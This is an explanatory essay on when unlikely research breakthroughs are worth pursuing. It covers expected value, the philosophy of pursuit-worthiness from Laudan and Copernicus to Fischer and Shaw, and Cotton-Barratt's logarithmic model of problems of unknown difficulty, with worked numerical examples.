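# Urgency and the probability of success: when an unlikely breakthrough is worth pursuing

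## What is the difference between being likely to succeed and being worth pursuing?

A research programme is a sustained line of work towards one result, such as a vaccine or a proof. People who fund a programme, or spend years working on it, have to ask whether it will probably reach its goal and whether working on it is the best thing they can do now. Decision theorists, philosophers of science, economists and grant-making foundations have all studied how the answers to these two questions can differ, because people have to commit money and talent to research before anyone knows what will work. Philosophers of science call an idea that deserves further work pursuit-worthy, and they keep that judgement separate from belief in the idea.

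A project can be sure to succeed and still be hardly worth pursuing. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *How to make a difference* gives an example from Britain in 2005, when a BBC journalist urged the public to save electricity by unplugging idle phone chargers. The Cambridge physicist David MacKay tested the advice with a watt meter. The meter read zero with two chargers plugged in, and reached one watt only after he added several more devices, including a laptop's power supply. He estimated that if nobody in Britain ever left a phone charger plugged in again, the country would save at most 0.01% of its energy use, so even a campaign that persuaded every household would achieve almost nothing.

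Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. Coefficient Giving regards the two as equally promising because each prevents 500 deaths on average. If the second grant could prevent 6,000 deaths, it would be the better choice, even though it would still fail nine times in ten. A funder therefore can't tell from the odds alone whether a grant is worth making, and can infer little about the odds from the fact that it is worth making.

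### The terms of the comparison

The probability of success is the chance that a programme reaches its goal, whoever does the work. A long shot is a programme that will probably fail to reach it. To compare long shots with surer things, most writers use expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an act A has the expected utility

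EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if one does A, and U(o) is the value of o.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain and wonders whether to take an umbrella. She values staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with her hands free at 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 for certain. Leaving it gives her 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would give her 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. In research, too, ranking the possible results is not enough. Everyone may agree that a cure would be better than a modest treatment, but the choice between the two programmes depends on how much better it would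 be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of this kind of choice, though it faces challenges over unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Philosophers still dispute whether a chance can be too small to act on. The theory is a reasonable place to start for ordinary long shots, with chances of a few per cent.

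Applied to a programme, it yields a short formula. Let S be the value of success and F the value of failure. Let p₀ be the probability of success without some extra unit of effort (a grant, say, or a year of one person's work) and p₁ the probability with it. The expected value is p₀S + (1 − p₀)F without the effort and p₁S + (1 − p₁)F with it. Subtract one from the other and what remains is

(p₁ − p₀) × (S − F).

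The left-hand bracket is the added chance, the difference that one more unit of effort makes to the probability of success. The right-hand bracket is the stakes, the difference in value between success and failure. Take away the cost of the effort, and the result is its net gain:

net gain = added chance × stakes − cost.

To be worth making, an effort's net gain must exceed its opportunity cost, not just zero. The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same people, money and time. A funder who will spend a fixed budget either way should not subtract both the money and what it could have achieved elsewhere, since that counts one loss twice. If two programmes would use the same budget, the money cancels out of the comparison, and only side effects, such as harm to third parties, still need to be subtracted.

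A larger possible loss raises the stakes, S − F. If failure means an epidemic, F is very low, so S − F is large even if success brings nothing better than ordinary life. Urgency is how much people lose by starting or finishing later. When delay lowers the added chance or shrinks the stakes, as it can when a deadline is approaching, effort now is worth more than the same effort next year.

The formula treats a programme as all or nothing. Much research that fails still produces useful by-products, and a fuller calculation would give those outcomes their own probabilities and values.

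80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides the same quantity, the good that one extra person or dollar does, into scale (how much better the world would be with the problem solved), solvability (what share of the problem a doubling of effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort goes into it already). Scale corresponds to the stakes, and the other two factors together correspond to the added chance, because one more researcher is a large proportional increase in a field of ten people and a negligible one in a field of ten thousand. The framework gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction in it. 80,000 Hours accepts this as an approximation, since someone averse to risk may not value the two equally.

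### Two programmes, one budget

Suppose a funder can spend its budget on one of two programmes. The safe programme has an 80% probability of success, which the budget would raise to 82%, and success is worth 100. The long shot has a 1% probability of success, which the budget would raise to 4%, and success is worth 1,000. Failure is worth zero in both cases, so the stakes equal the value of success.

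| Programme | Chance without the budget | Chance with the budget | Added chance | Stakes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe programme | 80% | 82% | 2 points | 100 | 2 |
| Long shot | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 1,000 | 30 |
| Long shot with a smaller prize | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 50 | 1.5 |

The long shot gains fifteen times as much from the budget as the safe programme does, though even with the money it has a 24 in 25 chance of failing. The opportunity cost is 2 for choosing the long shot and 30 for choosing the safe programme.

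The safe programme is better overall. With the budget, it has an expected value of 82 and the long shot has one of 40, so a country that could keep only one should keep the safe one. But the safe programme would have an expected value of 80 even without this funder's money, so the budget adds only 2 to it.

The extra money would rarely change the outcome. If it never turns a success into a failure, it decides the outcome of the safe programme in 2 cases out of 100, and of the long shot in 3. In the other cases, the funder pays for a success that would have happened anyway, or for a failure. So the safe programme will probably succeed, but the funding is slightly less likely to make a difference there than in the long shot.

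If the long shot's prize is cut from 1,000 to 50 and every probability stays the same, its gain falls to 1.5, and the safe programme, with a gain of 2, now ranks higher. The two gains are equal when the prize is about 67, which is 2 divided by 0.03. The long shot's low probability of success was never a reason to pursue it, and a funder who favours long odds for their own sake will mistakenly back it even when the prize is only 50.

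With the prize back at 1,000, the two programmes tie if the budget adds only 0.2 percentage points to the long shot's chances instead of 3. The estimate of the added chance could therefore be almost fifteen times too high and the long shot would still come out ahead. This wide margin matters because Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions err towards optimism more often than pessimism, and failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. It sees this as a practical reason to lean towards lower-risk grants even when a risky one looks better on paper. That seems right for close calls. If a long shot leads by only a tenth, a small error in the guessed probability could erase the lead.

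The example is simple because the budgets are equal. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) give a more general comparison for scientific ideas. If two ideas need the same effort, the one with the higher expected gain is more worth pursuing. If their expected gains are the same, the one that needs less effort is. Most real pairs differ in both respects, so people have to weigh gains against effort in detail, often without precise numbers.

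### Four mistakes

The most familiar error is to reject a programme because it will probably fail, which means considering only the 4% in the table. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the overall expected value was high enough. The mathematician Richard Hamming made a related complaint in *You and Your Research* (1986), a talk to researchers at Bell Communications Research. He said that the average scientist does routine, safe work almost all the time and so produces little.

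Part of the pull towards safe work may be psychological. The writer Young uses the term tractability bias for the habit of preferring tasks that show visible progress, and compares hard problems to besieging a castle, where there is no progress until the wall gives way. His evidence is mostly his own working life, and he goes too far when he ranks failure on important work above success on trivial work. Such a failure is no better if the effort never had a chance of changing the result. The philosopher Dellsén gives a more exact definition in *Promoting Scientific Progress*, where promoting progress means, roughly, increasing expected progress. By that standard, a project can promote progress even if it ends up producing none.

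The opposite error is to choose a programme because the problem is grave or the prize enormous. Hamming's examples were time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them during his years there. "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack," he said, using "important" in an unusual sense. In the terms of the formula, the stakes were immense but the added chance of success was close to nil, so the product was small. He did not want scientists to forget such problems altogether. By his account, great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way to attack one.

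Ageing is a less fanciful case. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of global ill health to it in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes. Both are reasons to work on it. But many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve, which 80,000 Hours treats as a major reason against working on it now, though one that the scale and neglect of the problem might outweigh. The seriousness of a problem makes solving it more valuable, but someone still has to estimate how much the work would increase the chance of success.

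People also confuse the whole field's chance of success with their own contribution to it. In the example, a funder who multiplies each programme's final probability by its prize gets 82 for the safe programme and 40 for the long shot, and picks the wrong one. Child immunisation is among the most effective measures in global health, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor has less to add. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars, whereas the cheapest life-saving programmes open to donors today, such as malaria medicines, cost around $3,000 per life. The same confusion can lead people to overlook a field with poor prospects, even though a single competent newcomer might improve them a good deal.

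The last mistake is to compare a programme with doing nothing rather than with other uses of the same effort. All three rows of the table beat doing nothing, including the long shot with the smaller prize, because every expected gain in it is above zero. Unplugging phone chargers also beats doing nothing, but the charger campaign should have been compared with something like home insulation, which by 80,000 Hours' calculation from MacKay's figures saves over 900 times as much energy per person. In *Scientific Promise*, the philosopher Fischer (2026) separates absolute pursuit-worthiness, whether a project is worth the effort at all, from comparative pursuit-worthiness, whether it is a better use of effort than its rivals. He points out that a fruitful theory may not deserve pursuit because others are more fruitful, and that a theory that is not very fruitful may deserve it because it is still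 the best use of a scientist's time.

Nobody can list every alternative, so Coefficient Giving uses a bar, a minimum expected return for grants, which lets staff judge one proposal without comparing it with every other. The bar represents the best other use of the money. If the foundation sets it too low, it will fund grants that do less good than the ones they displace. For an individual, the alternatives are also partly personal. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so two people who agree on a long shot's chances can rightly make different choices about joining it.

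## Why pursue an idea that will probably prove wrong?

A new scientific theory nearly always starts with less evidence than the theory it might replace. It has passed fewer tests, and its supporters have yet to work out most of its consequences. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theories, no new theory would get the attention it needs to catch up. But a scientist who takes one up seems to be going against the evidence. Philosophers call this the problem of innovation, and it challenges the view that scientists choose their work for good reasons.

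Fischer thinks scientists can have good reason to pursue a theory before they know whether it will succeed. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend had argued that whether a theory deserves work depends on how well it will perform, which scientists can only find out by working on it. He wrote that demanding a guarantee first is "putting the cart before the horse". As Fischer explains, this seems to leave scientists either taking up a theory out of hope or turning it down out of superstition. But investors and poker players also commit themselves before they know the outcome, and some of their bets are still more sensible than others.

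Hans Reichenbach and other logical positivists had an older answer, that philosophers should not look for good reasons at this stage. They assigned the invention of theories to a "context of discovery", which they left to historians and psychologists, and kept philosophy for the "context of justification", which concerns whether scientists have good grounds for the theory they have chosen. Decisions about what to work on fit neither context well, because scientists make them before there is any discovery to assess but still have to justify them, at least to their funders.

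### Accepting a theory and working on it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed that scientists choose theories in two contexts. In the context of acceptance, they choose which of several rival theories to treat "as if it were true". Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, gives an example of this: researchers deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer in a trial. In the context of pursuit, scientists decide what to investigate and develop, and they often choose a theory that is, in Laudan's words, "patently less acceptable" than its rivals. This is not irrational, because working on a theory does not commit anyone to believing it.

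Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers at a time when most research favoured stomach acid as the cause. Researchers did not yet have good reason to accept the theory, but it gave them plenty to test. It also turned out to be right, which makes it a favourable example for pursuing unproven ideas. Toy models better show the difference between pursuing an idea and accepting it, because the people who use them know from the start that they are false. Duerr and Fischer mention the Ising model of magnetism and Schelling's model of social segregation, which researchers still find worth exploring even though both grossly simplify their subjects on purpose.

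A theory can also be well established and leave little to do. The philosopher Thomas Nickles contrasts David Hilbert's work on invariant theory, a branch of algebra, with Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA. Both solved long-standing problems. Hilbert's solution ended a research programme, whereas Watson and Crick's started a new field, because the structure suggested how genetic material copies itself.

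Laudan offered a rule for each context. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, and they may always pursue the one that is currently solving them fastest. His example is John Dalton's atomic theory. Most chemists then explained reactions by "elective affinities", the preference of each element for certain partners, and that theory had a century of support. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which chemists could use to work out relative atomic weights from the weights of the elements in compounds. Under Laudan's rules, a chemist could reasonably work on the atomic theory while still accepting elective affinities.

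The rule was meant for new theories, but a new theory has no record of solving problems, so the rule gives the first people to work on it no reason to start. It also assumes that the recent pace of progress will continue, and that pace depends on how far back one looks. Particle physics seems slow since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but very successful over the whole twentieth century.

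Progress also depends on how many people work in a field, so a field may move slowly just because few do. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, had an intense first decade, then stagnated on the fringe of physics from about 1925 to 1955 before reviving. Duerr and Fischer point out that if only theories that progress fast were worth pursuing, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing in those thirty years. 80,000 Hours counts it in a problem's favour when few people are working on it.

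### What Copernicus had to judge

Sixteenth-century astronomers had inherited Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus proposed putting the Sun there instead. According to the historian Thomas Kuhn, astronomers divided over the proposal because they interpreted or weighted shared values such as simplicity and accuracy differently. Copernicus could explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards without using epicycles, the small circles riding on larger ones that had made the old system so complicated. But he had to bring epicycles back to predict the planets' positions accurately. His system also clashed with Aristotle's physics, in which stones fall because heavy things move towards the centre of the universe, where the Earth sits.

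Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that this cannot explain why Copernicus himself broke with the tradition. When he began, there was no worked-out Sun-centred system to compare with Ptolemy's, and by his own standards Ptolemy's was probably the most successful available. He disliked it, but that alone would not have made him abandon it. He also had to judge that further repairs were unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by rebuilding astronomy on a different basis. He could make both judgements before he had a better theory, and his starting point only had to be more promising than further repairs.

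The disagreement continued in much the same way after Copernicus published his system in 1543. Many astronomers admired him for eliminating the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet's uneven motion would look uniform. Tycho Brahe and a group at Wittenberg liked the technique so much that they tried to use it in Earth-centred systems. They disagreed with Copernicus about what to do next even though they agreed with him about what was good in his work.

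Astronomers also generally agreed that the conflict between a moving Earth and Aristotle's physics was a problem. Some took it as a reason to believe that the Earth stands still. Copernicus suggested instead that heaviness is a tendency of matter to gather into a globe, and Galileo later developed laws of motion that would hold on a moving Earth. Lichtenstein concludes that a theory's weaknesses can attract scientists by showing them what to work on, provided the approach is otherwise promising.

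To the objection that Copernicus simply thought Ptolemy's system had failed, Lichtenstein answers that a theory can fail in two senses: it may not have worked so far, or it may be unable to get any further. Failure so far is evidence of a dead end, but only the judgement that the theory is a dead end gives someone a reason to leave it. He also grants that an astronomer's confidence that the Earth is in the middle should influence the decision, so belief is still one of several considerations in choosing what to pursue. The historical claim is less secure than the distinction. Copernicus complained in his preface that the old system had lost its elegance, but Lichtenstein infers the two forward-looking judgements because the complaint alone would not explain what Copernicus did.

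### The economy of research

Knowing that it can be reasonable to pursue a weakly supported idea does not help anyone choose among a hundred of them. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who also worked as a government-funded geoscientist, complained that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood" while testing even one costs time, energy and money. He wanted scientists to select hypotheses as an investor selects investments, and he called this the economy of research. In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer puts the idea as a formula for a research project R:

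PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

PW is pursuit-worthiness and C is cost. EEG is the expected epistemic gain, where "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. It is the expected value of going ahead, with each outcome valued by what people would learn from it. A test of a hypothesis can end with scientists accepting it, rejecting it or withholding judgement, so

EEG = P(accept) × G(accept) + P(reject) × G(reject) + P(no verdict) × G(no verdict)

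where P is the probability of each ending and G is the gain in knowledge from it.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true. An experiment has a 70% chance of giving a verdict, whether or not the hypothesis is true, and its verdicts are never wrong. It then has a 7% chance of confirming the hypothesis, a 63% chance of refuting it and a 30% chance of leaving the question open. Suppose also that a confirmation is worth 100, a refutation 20 and an open question nothing, and that the experiment costs 15. The expected gain is 7 + 12.6 = 19.6, so the pursuit-worthiness, which is the expected gain minus the cost, is 4.6. Nearly two thirds of the expected gain comes from the chance of a refutation. If a refutation were worth nothing, the expected gain would be 7, which is less than the experiment's cost.

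The project in this example will probably succeed even though the idea will probably prove wrong, because the project's goal is to find out whether the idea is true. This reasoning applies only when the goal is knowledge. If a vaccine candidate fails its trial, researchers may learn which approach to drop, but the trial has not protected anyone from the disease.

The search for the Higgs boson shows how valuable a negative result can be. From the 1980s until 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whether or not it found the boson. There was no overwhelming consensus that it would, but physicists strongly agreed that ruling the boson out would also advance the field, and some thought that would have been the more interesting result. Fischer calls this a no-lose situation. It requires that the experiment decide the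 question and that both answers matter, whereas testing an unambitious hypothesis has little to offer either way.

Physicists stood to learn less from later searches at the collider if they found nothing. Many had expected new particles at energies not far above the Higgs boson's, because otherwise they would have to set the numbers in their theory with suspicious precision. More than a decade of searching found none. That cast doubt on their argument, but they still do not know whether new particles exist at higher energies. Anyone who proposes a more powerful collider, at a cost of billions of dollars, has to explain why it should do better. Fischer thinks the poor recent record is not enough to reject such a machine, because nobody knows whether the failures would continue at those energies.

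The expected gain from the formula also includes what people would have learned without the project. If another laboratory is about to run the same experiment, the formula still gives 19.6, but a second experiment adds much less. As with the added chance, a funder has to subtract what would happen anyway.

Fischer himself doubts that anyone can calculate precise scores. Knowledge and cost would need a common unit, and nobody has a good way to express a better understanding of gravity in dollars. The calculation also requires a list of every possible outcome and its probability. In foundational research, which tries to answer basic questions with no application in view, interim results often force scientists to change the project, so the most important outcome may not be on the list.

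The lack of a common unit makes it hardest to judge absolute pursuit-worthiness, or whether a project is worth the effort at all, because doing so means weighing knowledge directly against cost. The exception is a project with costs and no benefits, which Duerr and Fischer say one can reject without considering anything else. Comparing two projects is easier when they cost about the same, because one can then ignore cost, but someone still has to rank different kinds of knowledge.

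Duerr and Fischer use the economic framework mainly to show that any account of pursuit has to settle what the benefits and costs are, who judges them and how to compare them. In their own account, the benefits are the qualities that make a theory good, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena. Someone deciding whether to pursue a theory, rather than accept it, may count the qualities it has a reasonable prospect of acquiring as well as those it already has.

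The effort needed to develop an idea depends partly on how simple and familiar it is. Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system, with light electrons circling a heavy nucleus. The resemblance was poor evidence that atoms are built that way, but it made the idea easier to develop, because he could start from a kind of system physicists already understood.

Competent judges may weigh these qualities differently, and Duerr and Fischer accept that some disagreement will remain. They ask only that each judge's weighting be consistent with that judge's verdicts on other cases. This makes it harder to bend the standards for a favourite project, but two consistent judges can still disagree about which project to fund.

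### Is promise visible only when research is urgent?

The philosopher Jamie Shaw takes Feyerabend's worry further than most. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* quotes him as arguing that scientists judge a proposal by what they know now, but the research may overturn the standard they used, in which case they can only tell afterwards whether it was worth doing. Shaw therefore defends what he calls the equivalence principle, that we can treat all research proposals as equally likely to succeed, which would make choosing between them a matter of taste.

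Shaw applies the principle only to "luxury science", research without a timeline set by any practical or moral need. Experimental tests of Hawking radiation, the faint glow that black holes should give off, are one example. Developing a vaccine against a fast-spreading virus is "urgent science", which does have such a timeline. Shaw argues that people can rank proposals in urgent science by their promise. He bases this partly on studies that compare reviewers' scores with later results, and concludes from them that some prediction is possible up to about five years ahead but not beyond. In a separate paper, he argues that the terms "basic" and "applied" research make sense only within urgent science.

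Fischer replies that foundational research has its own timelines. If a project promises no results for decades, researchers drift away to work that will earn them recognition, and once too few remain, the project ends and its results are lost for good. Particle physicists worry that if no large machine follows the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no experiments to train on, and the skills will disappear. Fischer also thinks Shaw has misidentified what makes urgent research more predictable. When people can state clearly what they need, they can divide the work into steps and check each one, with or without a deadline.

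The second reply is stronger. Particle physicists may have good reason to decide soon, but that doesn't help them predict which project will pay off, and Fischer agrees that success in foundational research is harder to predict. Urgency also doesn't guarantee good research. Stojanovic (2023) finds in *Pursuitworthiness in urgent research* that work on pressing sustainability problems often has dubious methods and aims.

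Shaw's conclusion is also too strong because, even if nobody can predict success in luxury science, funders still have reasons to prefer some projects to others. One of two proposals with the same chance of success could cost a hundred times as much as the other, or answer a far more important question. With current technology, physicists would need a collider about a tenth as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to study the energies at which gravity affects particle collisions. They can rule out building it on practical grounds without predicting what they would find.

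### When is it wrong not to pursue a question?

A question can be worth pursuing even if no particular person has to pursue it. A philosopher may think climate research extremely important and still have no duty to do any, because she lacks the training. In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) base their account of pursuit on when others can fairly criticise a scientist's choice. They call it the apokritic model, from a Greek word for answering, because it rests on norms for asking and answering questions.

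A norm of this kind may require that some scientists with the relevant capability pursue any question that has a certain feature. Fischer gives the example of a pandemic. If scientists who could develop a vaccine to help prevent it do not try, others can criticise them. This criticism can be fair even if the vaccine is unlikely to work. A norm may also forbid research, such as an experiment that makes laboratory animals suffer unnecessarily.

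These norms hold only until something weightier overrides them, so a virologist may leave one urgent question for a more urgent one. Fischer objects that DiMarco and Khalifa do not explain how to decide which consideration is weightier. If the only way to develop the vaccine involves harming animals, the obligation to develop it conflicts with the prohibition on harming them. The obligation to fight a pandemic also does not determine which of many approaches a scientist should try. Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh costs and benefits from the beginning, and they treat capability as part of the cost. If nobody yet has the skills to answer a question, scientists should ask what it would take to acquire them before giving up on it.

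DiMarco and Khalifa are right to make the obligation to do this work depend on what each scientist can do, since weighing benefits against drawbacks doesn't by itself determine who has to do it. But their norm still applies to "some scientists", so it doesn't specify how many are enough, or when one more virologist would do more good by working on a neglected disease.

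## How much does extra effort add when nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Whether one more virologist would do more good on a pandemic vaccine or on a neglected disease depends on how much she would raise the chance of success in each. For some kinds of work, people can estimate this quite well. A government that wants to give every child a laptop can estimate the cost, and a publisher knows roughly how long it takes to proofread a 100,000-word book. Nobody has figures like these for building an economical fusion reactor, or for settling Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. People only need to solve such a problem once, and they have rarely solved anything similar enough to compare it with.

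### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for these cases. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D, and that work on it yields nothing until the total reaches D units, when the whole problem is solved. Nobody knows D, often not even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this much uncertainty is that no range of difficulties from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

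He then spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. If x is the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and y is the most, the chance that z units are enough is

P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a solvable problem needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. That range contains three tenfold steps, and each gets a third of the probability, which is slightly more than the 30% test allows. So 100 researcher-years have a one in three chance of being enough. Every doubling of the total adds the same ten percentage points (ln 2 / ln 1,000), whether it takes the effort from 20 to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000.

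Now suppose researchers have spent 100 researcher-years and failed, and have learned nothing except that the problem needs more than 100. Difficulties below 100 drop out, and the remaining belief covers the range from 100 to 10,000. The chance that the next Δ units will succeed is

added chance = ln((z + Δ)/z) / ln(y/z)

and for ten more researcher-years this gives ln(1.1)/ln(100) = 0.095/4.605, or about 2.1%. When Δ is small compared with z, the top line is close to Δ/z, so

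added chance ≈ (Δ/z) × 1/ln(y/z).

The added chance is therefore roughly proportional to the new effort divided by the effort already spent. Other starting points give these results for the same problem:

| Researcher-years already spent without success | Chance that 10 more succeed | Chance that doubling the total succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 11% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.43% | 30% |

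Ten more researcher-years add about fifteen times as much to the chance of success after the first 20 as after the first 1,000. The last column rises only because the model assumes that 10,000 researcher-years must be enough to solve the problem. This assumption matters more as the total approaches that limit.

The upper limit is the hardest number to guess, but a large error in it changes the estimate fairly little. Raising the limit from 10,000 researcher-years to a million only halves the chance that ten more researcher-years after the first 100 will succeed, from 2.1% to 1.0%. Cotton-Barratt also considers a model for even deeper ignorance, with no upper limit. In that model, each extra unit of effort adds a chance of α/z, where z is the effort already spent and α is a constant that describes how likely very large difficulties are. The effort already spent therefore matters in the same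 way.

Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. If it may not have one, the result has to be multiplied by the probability that it does, which should fall as failures accumulate.

People often know too much for the model to apply as it stands. For example, they know that another $100 will not deliver fusion power today. A task may include a long, predictable part, which sets a minimum for the total effort, or a slow method may be sure to work, which sets a maximum. A comment under the essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of COVID-19. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $1 million to $2 million would still have achieved next to nothing, because neither sum could supply billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped substantially.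 The comment calls the model an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption that people should drop once they understand a particular problem's structure.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

If one funder turns down a piece of research, somebody else will usually do it later, so extra money mostly brings the solution forward. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt therefore multiplies the added chance by B, the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. With an added chance of k/z per unit of effort, where k stands for everything except the effort already spent, the expected benefit of one more unit is

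k × B × 1/z.

These are the three factors of the 80,000 Hours framework, with k as tractability (solvability), B as importance (scale) and 1/z as neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and he took the match as some evidence that it is sound.

People who use the framework usually define its terms so that they multiply neatly:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
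- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The product is the good done per extra dollar. This is true of any problem because the middle terms cancel, so the definitions alone predict nothing. The model of unknown difficulty adds a claim that could be false, that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem, however many people already work on it.

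The model also suggests that tractability varies less than one might expect. A doubling of the work has a chance of ln 2/ln(y/z) of solving the problem. That is 15% if the problem could need up to 100 times the work already done, and still 5% if it could need up to a million times as much. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion by taking 10% per doubling as the baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%. The essay argues that a thousandfold effort would give humanity a much better chance than that even on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy rarely stay neglected. Importance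 can vary far more. Malaria, for instance, kills about a thousand times as many people as the nerve disease ALS.

The argument depends on a hunch about what a thousandfold effort could do, and it has clear exceptions. Clearing a heap of rubbish takes about the same effort per cartload throughout, so it makes no sense to measure that effort in doublings. Other problems may be impossible, or nobody may know how to begin, as with teleportation in Hamming's talk. Such obstacles can be the reason a problem is neglected. One commenter on the essay looked into funding adaptation to extreme heat and could not find any organisation to give the money to. A small z raises the added chance only if the next researcher has something useful to do.

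When other funders are also spending R a year on a problem, one extra dollar brings the solution forward by about 1/R years. If their spending grows steadily and they don't react to the newcomer, the expected benefit per dollar comes to roughly

pB / (R × ln(y/z))

where p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year and that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year. He gives even odds of success by the time people have done 100 times as much work as they have so far. The result is about $22 of benefit for every dollar.

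He presents this as a reason for a more careful calculation, and it can't support much more than that. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* warns that the formula is only suitable when a solution within a decade or two is at least plausible. A commenter applies the formula to research on ageing and finds it slightly less promising than the best direct health programmes. The commenter also reports an earlier estimate that was a couple of orders of magnitude higher, probably made in a more optimistic mood. The logarithm reduces the effect of mistakes about difficulty, but a mistake about the benefit or current spending changes the result by the same factor.

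### Diminishing returns across a field

The logarithm describes what people should expect from a single problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt argues that it can also describe a whole field. Suppose a field has many separate problems, with difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude and benefits unrelated to difficulty. Researchers who take the easiest first will find about as many problems that take 100 to 1,000 units of work as problems that take 10 to 100. The harder batch yields about the same benefit for ten times the work, so each doubling of total work adds about the same benefit.

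If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, results should arrive at a steady pace. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line, even though resources have grown exponentially. He accepts that drug research may have slowed for other reasons too.

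The pattern is weaker in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study in which Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in new ones. Under a square-root relation, quadrupling the workforce doubles the number of first-rate contributors, so newcomers to a young field may add more than the logarithm suggests. But it is hard to know how well a count of good researchers measures progress.

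Diminishing returns also mean that the average contribution overstates what the next person will add. In the example with a range of 10 to 10,000, a plan for 1,000 researcher-years has a two in three chance of success, which averages 0.067 percentage points per researcher-year. One more researcher-year would add only about 0.014 points. Dividing a field's chance of success by its headcount would therefore exaggerate a newcomer's contribution almost fivefold.

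### Problems that are either solved or not

"Share of the problem solved" has a clear meaning for a programme that gives cash to poor families. Each further 1% is worth about as much as the last, even if the programme then stops. But 99 steps of a 100-step proof are worth little if nobody ever finds the last one. Importance is zero until the final step if progress on the proof is measured by work done, and tractability is zero until then if it is measured by benefit obtained. 80,000 Hours avoids this by treating a share as a chance of solving the whole problem, but people may then wrongly imagine that part of the benefit is already secured.

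Multiplying averages can also give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two puzzles is in a box. One pays $1,000 and has a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour, while the other pays $1 and has a 99% chance. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of about 50% values an hour's work at nearly $250. The hour is worth only about $1, because the large prize comes with the tiny chance. Research problems may well follow the same pattern if the most valuable ones are also the hardest.

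Redrawing a problem's boundaries can also inflate its score. Suppose a plan would vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 who can't be reached because they live in a war zone. The problem's importance rises about a thousandfold. Anyone who assumes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100 will conclude that the plan is now at least ten times better, though the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

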